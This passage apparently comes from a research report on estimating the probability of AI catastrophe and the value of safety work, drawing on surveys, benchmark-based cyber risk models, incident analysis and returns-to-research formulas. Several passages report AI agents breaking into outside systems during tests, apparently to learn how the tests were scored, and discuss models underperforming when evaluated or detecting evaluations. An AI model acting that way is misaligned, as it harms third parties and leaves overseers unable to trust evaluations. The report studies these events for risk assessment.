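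In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute also reports LEAP estimates of the same probability under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a 10% chance if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's low figures therefore seem to include some government action already, and a funder who reduced them further to allow for it would count it twice.

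The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But the superforecasters' probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by that date was less than half the experts'.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey with a similarly low threshold for harm. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million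 deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, as the most severe risk, with a 21.5% chance. A modeller can't add up the 24 probabilities, because a single disaster could count under several headings. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A modeller also can't use 21.5% as the probability of existential catastrophe, because an outcome can count as catastrophic at $100 billion in damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused.

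Unlike most of the other studies, Saeri and colleagues also asked for estimates in a world with practical safeguards. The estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%, so the experts expected those safeguards to remove at most slightly more than half of the probability. That fraction is a rough guide to the relative risk reduction from a whole set of measures, and a single research project would achieve much less.

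### Answers from language models

Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, giving a probability, a range and a short explanation. At the models' default settings, the mean was 10.2% and the median 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers.

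The 241 estimates are not independent, because developers train language models on much the same text, which includes discussions of AI risk and probably the survey question with its published results. Kauk found references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. Developers also train their models in how to respond, which may push them towards similar moderate answers. The standard error of the mean, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, is about 0.3 points. That calculation assumes independent answers, so the average is less precise than this.

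Shared training data matters because errors that all the models have in common do not average out. If the error in each answer has a correlation of *ρ* with the error in every other, *n* answers contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models provide about as much information as two independent estimates. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much as fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true risk, and the narrow spread of answers doesn't help, because models that had all copied the same mistaken source would also agree.

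Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying of a published average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer kept about the same best guess but raised the top of their range. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, a modeller who already uses the human survey should give the 10% little extra weight.

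In July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. On 10 September 2026, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about two and a half times that of the LEAP experts.

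The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference that the median does not show. All four were among the most capable models available, so the disagreement does not come from including weak ones.

### Comparing the figures

The studies differ in the event, the deadline and the kind of respondent:

| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
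| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
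| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Four language models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Estimates depend heavily on which event the question describes. The LEAP experts' medians for 2050 were 62% for the smaller disaster and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity, which differ by a factor of about 30. Even the death of a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe. The XPT and LEAP threshold also excludes disempowerment without mass deaths, which the AI Impacts question includes.

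Estimates by individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without stating a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

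Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Portfolio reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Businesses might take a few years to adopt such machines, but AI Impacts finds a gap of 56 years hard to explain. People's answers about extinction may depend just as much on the phrasing.

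Readers can also mistake what an answer refers to. LEAP asked its experts to predict what percentage of panel members would later say that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched the world in 2030. Their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. Saeri and colleagues make a different mistake. They attribute a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI to the XPT's "forecasters", but that figure was the domain experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters'.

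The clearest case of selection is a Harvard audience that answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people who came to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers somewhat too.

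The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A survey of people who have recently heard one side's best arguments may therefore mostly measure how persuasive those arguments were.

Selection bias among AI researchers is harder to correct for because it could raise or lower their risk estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These people may expect powerful AI sooner, which would raise their estimates, or may be more confident that it will turn out well, which would lower them.

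### What a good forecasting record shows

Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to events a few months or years away. They get regular feedback on such questions and can correct their habits, but nobody has had feedback on predictions of human extinction.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to decide between the two XPT groups' forecasts. Nobody would be left to compare them if AI had caused extinction. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that it would not do so by then, and the domain experts gave 97%. These probabilities are so close that if extinction had not happened, a person who had trusted the groups equally should raise their credence that the superforecasters' figure is the better one only from 50% to 50.7%.

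The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. That evidence gives a modeller no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or vice versa.

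The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters did so by more. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems also became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before other forecasters had expected in 2021.

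Forecasters who correctly judge how AI capabilities affect risk can still underestimate the risk if they expect those capabilities to arrive too late. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants had expected that to happen after 2030, but a model had done it by April 2025.

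However, the superforecasters' errors about AI progress probably explain only part of their low estimates. Those who worked through Carlsmith's six steps reached a low overall probability mainly because they expected people to contain the damage, and their answers to questions about test scores do not show whether they were right about that.

Smaller disasters could provide a better check. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage may resolve within a few years, and people will see how quickly governments and companies respond. If they respond badly, the superforecasters' reason for giving low probabilities to larger disasters will look weaker.

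Some critics conclude that the estimates are too weak to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they are not based on any validated method, and that putting numbers on vague intuitions makes them look more rigorous than they are. The essay limits this criticism to existential risk, and one of its writers advises LEAP. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also suggests that people who find the question too complicated just make up a number.

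These critics are right that a survey median summarizes opinion rather than measuring risk. But a funder still has to decide whether to pay for safety work, and any decision based on expected value implies some range for the probability. How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If two projects would remove 1% and 2% of the same AI risk for the same cost, the second is the better choice whether that risk is 0.38% or 16%. The probability matters much more to someone choosing between AI safety and another cause, because it multiplies the value of the AI work but not the value of the other cause.

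### Combining the answers

To use a set of answers in a model, the modeller usually reduces them to one number. There are three common ways to do it:

- The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people.
- The median is the middle answer when the modeller puts them in order.
- The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The modeller multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and converts the resulting odds *o* back to a probability with *o* / (1 + *o*).

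Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. If a panel of three people gave exactly those answers, their odds would be 1/99, 1/9 and 1/3. The product of these odds is about 0.000374, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.072, which is a probability of 6.7%. The table shows what each method implies for a project that removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people.

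| Method | Probability entered in the model | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 9.6 million |
| Median | 10% | 8.0 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.7% | 5.4 million |

The highest value is almost twice the lowest, although every row uses the same three people's opinions. The choice of method can matter more with real data. In the 2023 survey, the mean was over three times the median.

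The methods also react differently to extreme answers. If the first person says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean falls from 12% to 11.7% and the median stays at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 6.7% to 1.5%, and an answer of 0% would bring it to zero. Some respondents in the 2023 survey answered 0% and others 100%, so a modeller could not use the geometric mean of odds without first replacing those answers with less extreme ones. The result would depend heavily on the replacements.

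The mean suits a funder who thinks that one of the respondents is right but has no idea which. Each answer is then an equally likely value of the baseline risk, so the model should use their mean. However, a few careless or insincere high answers can raise the mean a lot. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the high answers are, but if some of those answers are well founded, using it leaves out much of the value of safety work.

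The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members have good reasons for very low or very high probabilities, because it is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone in the group sees evidence that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean generally do not. But survey respondents may have thought about the question for only a minute, and then the difference between 1% and 0.01% may mean very little. For a survey like AI Impacts', a funder would do better to use the arithmetic mean, check how much of it comes from the highest answers, and see whether using the median instead would change the decision.

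None of the three methods shows whether the people who give the highest estimates think safety work can help. Suppose the person who answered 25% believes that alignment is impossible and the project would achieve nothing, while the other two still expect it to remove 1% of the risk. Multiplying each person's probability by the reduction that person expects, then averaging, gives 2.9 million expected lives saved. Using the mean probability of 12% and a 1% reduction gives 9.6 million.

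## Estimates built from tests and incidents

The probabilities in Carlsmith's steps and in the surveys are opinions about events that nobody has observed. Engineers who assess nuclear plants also use expert opinion, but they combine it with failure rates they can measure, such as how often a pump fails to start. Researchers are now adapting these engineers' methods to AI, using test scores and incident reports in place of pump records.

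### Methods from nuclear engineering

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from one initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works.

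Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail together, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as high. Engineers can check all of these rates against maintenance records.

The method assumes that people can list the ways a system might fail before it fails. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings, make decisions in ways nobody can fully inspect, and can hide their errors when they fail.

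### From a test score to a yearly loss

Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for assessing AI risk. One uses a network of linked variables to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as a pause in deployment. The other, from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the harm itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of these, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and lock a firm's data and demand payment.

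The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The standard lists for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations. The researchers kept a small set, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and attacks they expected AI to help with.

They then split each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

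The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack must get through several stages. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 50 firms a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total loss of $100 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 30%, the loss would reach about $286 million.

The third step is to estimate the factors for a world without useful AI, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. An expert reviews each of these baselines. To test this review process, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer a model with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one trial with one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than genuine mistakes.

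Next, the researchers linked each factor to a measured capability. For the cyber models, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. The cyber models' "state of the art" results therefore describe systems that are now a year old.

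Experts then estimate each factor at each level of capability. Each level corresponds to a test task, and the experts suppose that attackers have full access to an AI system that reliably solves that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts answered again. Murray and colleagues invited 43 people to do this, and nine accepted.

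The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. A computer fits a probability curve to each answer, draws a random value from every curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses the answers of a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one factor can be pessimistic about the others too. (Among Carlsmith's reviewers, keeping each person's answers together doubled the average risk.) For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve has this mean:

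mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Here *m* is the best guess, and *a* and *b* are the curve's lowest and highest possible values. An expected-value model uses the mean, which is 30 for a best guess of 20 with limits of 10 and 90.

### What the ransomware scenario found

Murray and colleagues also prompted a language model to answer the questions as five imaginary security experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The human experts' actual estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

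The human experts' distribution was also very lopsided. A few very high estimates raised the mean above more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it. Another gave the same value for every level of capability.

Only the language model estimated the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios. AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large firms. The loss fell partly because the language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If the limits in the example above narrow from 10 and 90 to 15 and 25,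 the mean drops from 30 to 20 even though the best guess is still 20. A reader could mistake that drop for evidence that AI makes attacks less harmful.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the tenfold gap between two sets of estimators supports that advice. The test scores are measurements, but the link from a score to the number of successful crimes is still a matter of opinion. The method adds a clear record of which opinions matter. For instance, a funder can see that a defence that halves the chance of success at one stage also halves the expected loss, if attackers do not adapt.

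The result is a yearly loss in dollars from one kind of crime, not the probability of an existential catastrophe. Murray and colleagues believe the method could extend to cases where people lose control of an AI system, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss-of-control cases have no world without AI to serve as a baseline, and no obvious equivalent to a count of criminal groups.

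### Difficulties that remain open

Jackson and colleagues listed unsolved problems after a workshop with 22 experts. One is that the factors in a model depend on each other. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Murray and colleagues add that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

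The tests can also introduce a shared error if they fail to reveal what a system can do, perhaps because it performs below its ability when tested. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input in a model that included it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests badly understate a system's abilities, and that the true loss is 20 times the estimate in that case and equal to it otherwise. The expected loss is then 2.9 times the estimate, and more than two thirds of it comes from the case in which the tests were wrong.

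Most risk models also describe a single moment, but defenders improve their systems, attackers change tactics, and the AI available to both changes within months. Modellers can include these changes, but each adds parameters that somebody has to guess. The workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, since it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

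Sets of scenarios and lists of steps to disaster both leave out some routes, so the participants thought many current methods produce lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a funder compare two defences against the same attack, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound. It is hardest to judge how many routes have been covered for loss of control, because there are no past cases and researchers have no agreed list of stages like the one they use for cyberattacks.

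Using language models as experts would make it cheaper to cover more scenarios, but modellers would then rely on AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are. Errors in those judgements could grow as the systems become more capable, if the systems also get better at detecting evaluations.

The most serious problem is that the results are hard to check, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. Parts of a model are easier to check. Researchers can run randomised trials in which novices attempt a task with or without AI, then compare the difference in performance with the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues also note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses do not change, part of the model is probably wrong.

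Until better checks exist, Jackson and colleagues favour using several models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the same three defences in the same order, which would be enough for someone choosing among the three.

Sienicki and Sienicki considered the whole route from an AI failure to human extinction and chose not to assign it a probability. They accept that a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, assumptions about how people use AI, evidence and definition of the outcome are all clear. They recommend comparing the routes that two assessments assume before comparing their final probabilities. They also distinguish between observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and claims about permanent outcomes. The ransomware model mostly concerns the first two, while *p* in an expected-value model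 of existential risk depends on the third.

### What incidents can add

Real failures provide evidence that tests cannot, and several occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

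These cases show that developers' agents have reached outside systems without permission. How far they should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on what a person expected beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that developers contain their agents poorly and a 70% chance that they contain them well. This person puts the probability of a known breakout within a year at 80% if containment is poor and 20% if it is good. After a breakout, they should raise their probability of poor containment from 30% to 63%. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with poor containment and 5% with good containment, their total estimate rises from 9.5% to 14.5%.

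Another person might think security tests push agents so hard that breakouts are likely even at careful companies. If that person put the probability of a breakout under good containment at 70%, the same news would raise their total only from 9.5% to 9.9%.

Precursor analysis makes fuller use of incidents. It estimates the rate of a rare disaster from partial failures that happen more often. For each partial failure, engineers estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They add up those chances and divide by the time over which they collected the records:

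rate of disaster = sum of the chances that each partial failure became a disaster ÷ time observed

Suppose a group of nuclear plants has run for 1,000 reactor-years and had five partial failures, each with a 1 in 500 chance of ending in core damage. The estimated rate is 5 × 1/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged. The 1 in 500 comes from an event tree, and engineers can test the pumps and generators it depends on.

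An analyst could begin in the same way with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and the chance that they stop it once they have detected it. In an invented example, there are ten serious incidents a year, people detect 80% of them in time, and they stop 90% of those. They therefore stop 72% of all incidents and fail to stop 2.8 a year.

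The next input is the chance that such an incident grows into an existential catastrophe. A chance of 1 in 10,000 gives a yearly risk of about 0.03%, and a chance of 1 in 100 gives about 2.8%. Equipment tests can't show which figure is right, because the remaining safeguards include governments, rival companies and the ability of societies to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that recovery rates from local incidents are not direct estimates of recovery from a civilisation-scale disaster. Better incident records would improve the first part of the calculation but would not resolve this hundredfold disagreement.

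The count of incidents is uncertain too. If 700 agents join one attack, an analyst could record one incident or 700. One seems more sensible, since the agents are in the same test and communicate with each other, but the choice changes the estimated rate by a factor of 700. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of comparable tests, including those that ended without trouble, and outsiders rarely know it. A rate from 2026 may be a poor guide to later years, when systems will be more capable.

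An analyst must also decide which danger an incident is a precursor to. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This behavior fits Carlsmith's concern about systems gaining access they should not have, but it is weak evidence that a system would try to keep power over people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not automatically support the others.

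Reporting is also patchy. The workshop participants worried that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, and that records often do not show what the AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues write that near misses and precursors are not well documented. Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a possible model, because it let airlines share information they were reluctant to give directly to regulators.

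Even when every incident is reported, the average danger of an incident can rise while the total risk falls. For example, if there are 80 minor incidents a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 20 serious ones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the yearly risk is 0.28%. If better monitoring prevents half of the minor incidents, the risk falls to 0.24%, but the average incident is over 40% more likely to end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar warning about judging safety measures by how recoverable the remaining disasters are.

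### Risk grades in words

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the model's test results and known risks. In recent cards, they grade the risk from misalignment in words such as "low". Developers have access to internal tests and incident records that outsiders lack, so a modeller should not ignore their grades.

A modeller can compare the grades a developer gives to successive AI models if the developer has not changed the scale. A move from "very low" to "low" is a reason to look for what changed. The evidence behind a grade is often more useful than the grade itself, because a measured rate of bad behaviour or successful detection can be used directly in an expected-value model like the ones above.

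A word such as "low" cannot serve as *p*. One reader may take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 20, which would change the value of the same safety project by a factor of 50. Nobody could later show that the grade was wrong, either. Murray and colleagues make this complaint about words such as "significantly" in risk assessments. They contrast such words with the US aviation rule, which requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to give each level of likelihood a defined range of odds. If developers did this for their grades, a modeller could at least enter a range for *p*.

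Developers also have commercial reasons to present their risks as small, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Participants in their workshop wanted independent organisations to check developers' risk models.

Finally, a grade for one model covers a much narrower event than AI causing an existential catastrophe this century. It is usually based on the developer's current safeguards, and it leaves out other companies' systems and later models. Small risks from many models can also add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of ten developers.

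## From the probability of catastrophe to the effect of one more researcher

Surveys, lists of steps and test results help to estimate the baseline risk *p*. A funder also needs the relative reduction *r*, the share of that risk that an extra project or researcher would remove. Nobody has measured *r* either, and far fewer people have tried to estimate it. Most who have tried rely on a general rule about how progress on a hard problem grows with effort.

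### Problems of unknown difficulty

The rule comes from work on research problems such as fusion power, where people cannot say even to the nearest power of ten how much effort a solution will take. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) estimated the value of extra work on such problems, building on an earlier essay about the chance of success.

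In that essay, Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a fixed difficulty *D*. Researchers solve the problem completely once they have put in *D* units of effort, and they get nothing before that. Someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude has no reason to think that *D* is more likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years than between 10,000 and 100,000. The model therefore spreads *D* evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible value *x* to a highest plausible value *y*. This gives:

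chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the fraction of the range that researchers have covered, measured on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of effort, *z*, adds the same amount to the numerator and therefore the same chance of success, whether effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from 400,000 to 800,000.

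Suppose alignment would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range contains about ten doublings, each of which adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of success. If researchers have already put in 15,000 researcher-years, they had a 39% chance of succeeding by now. They have not succeeded, so *D* must be above 15,000, which leaves only about six doublings. The probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so each remaining doubling adds about 16.5 points (ln 2 divided by ln 66.7).

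Failure raises the value of the next doubling because it rules out the easy cases while the upper limit stays at 1,000,000. Someone who takes the failure as a sign that the upper limit was too low would expect less from the next doubling.

A doubling at this stage means another 15,000 researcher-years. The chance that a single extra researcher-year solves the problem is:

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

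With 15,000 years already spent, this is about 1 in 63,000. The answer depends only weakly on the guess about the hardest case. Raising the upper limit from 1 million to 100 million researcher-years would cut the value of the next doubling by slightly more than half, to 7.9 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt argues that guesses about difficulty will rarely change the result by more than about a factor of ten, as long as the problem might be easy and is likely to be soluble at all. The second condition would not hold if there were a large chance that alignment is impossible.

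The next step is to turn a chance of success into a value. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes that someone will probably find the solution eventually and that extra work brings it forward. The value of one more dollar is then roughly:

*p*ₛ × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

In this formula, *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p*ₛ is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. With a benefit of $1 trillion, spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the effort so far, each extra dollar is worth about $22.

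Models of AI safety work must include the probability of finishing in time, because a solution to alignment that arrives after a catastrophe is worth nothing, whereas a late solution to fusion only delays cheap energy by some years. If the field will have put in 60,000 researcher-years by the time highly capable AI arrives, an extra year of work today raises that total to 60,001. The extra year changes the outcome only if *D* lies between those two numbers, which has a probability of about 1 in 252,000. That is a quarter of the estimate that ignores the work others will do before the deadline.

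*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents an online calculator that uses a method of Cotton-Barratt's and handles the deadline in the same way. Users enter the existential risk from highly capable AI that would remain after all the expected safety work, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert, and the size of the community when such systems arrive. If they enter 10%, 5% and 10,000 people, the doubling lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Divided among the 10,000 extra people, that is a 1 in 2 million chance each of averting a catastrophe.

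One reader of the post objected that each person's work is worth more early than late, since some research has to happen in sequence and adding many people later cannot speed it up. The reply was that this is true but would, at a guess, change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

### Where the logarithmic rule fails

The even spread over orders of magnitude represents ignorance about how hard a problem is, so it fails when people know something definite about the problem. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part of known size. If any alignment method needed 20,000 researcher-years of routine testing, for example, a field that had put in only 15,000 could not succeed in its next 1,000 researcher-years, however easy the rest turned out to be. In the opposite case, people know of a slow method that will work, so the chance of success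 jumps when total effort reaches the amount that method requires.

Researchers can also often see that a solution is not close. For example, nobody thinks that spending another $100 on fusion today will solve it today. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters less than it seems to, because an extra unit of work helps mostly by increasing the total amount of work done by later dates.

The assumption that a problem is either solved or unsolved suits a mathematical conjecture better than alignment, where partial progress might lower the risk. But a field made up of many separate problems can also show logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce.

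The pattern is less reliable at the start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. With square-root returns, each doubling of effort multiplies progress by about 1.4, so later doublings add more than earlier ones. Alignment research is young, so a logarithmic model may undervalue the field's growth. But the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress, and no one has a comparable count for alignment.

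### From average to marginal effect

In 2022, Jordan Taylor published a model of the value of an AI safety career. Hazem (2026) found no other earlier attempt when building the newer model in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*. Taylor calculated what a career would achieve under several combinations of opinions about AI, from sceptical to worried. One key input was a 10% chance that the alignment research community would avert disaster if AI was on course to be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter. Taylor divided this chance by the expected number of people in the field.

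Taylor concluded that someone would have to be confident of three things to consider safety work unimportant: that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon for other reasons.

A commenter objected that the division gave the average effect of a researcher, but that someone choosing a career needs the marginal effect, which is the change one more person makes. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster, an average of 0.01 percentage points each. If the first 500 alone would have had an 8% chance, the other 500 added only 2 percentage points, or 0.004 each. The average would then overstate the value of joining by a factor of 2.5.

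The size of this correction depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns, the marginal effect is half the average. With logarithmic returns, it is the average divided by ln(*z*/*x*), where *x* is the effort at which research started to help. If effort is now a hundred times *x*, the marginal effect is less than a quarter of the average.

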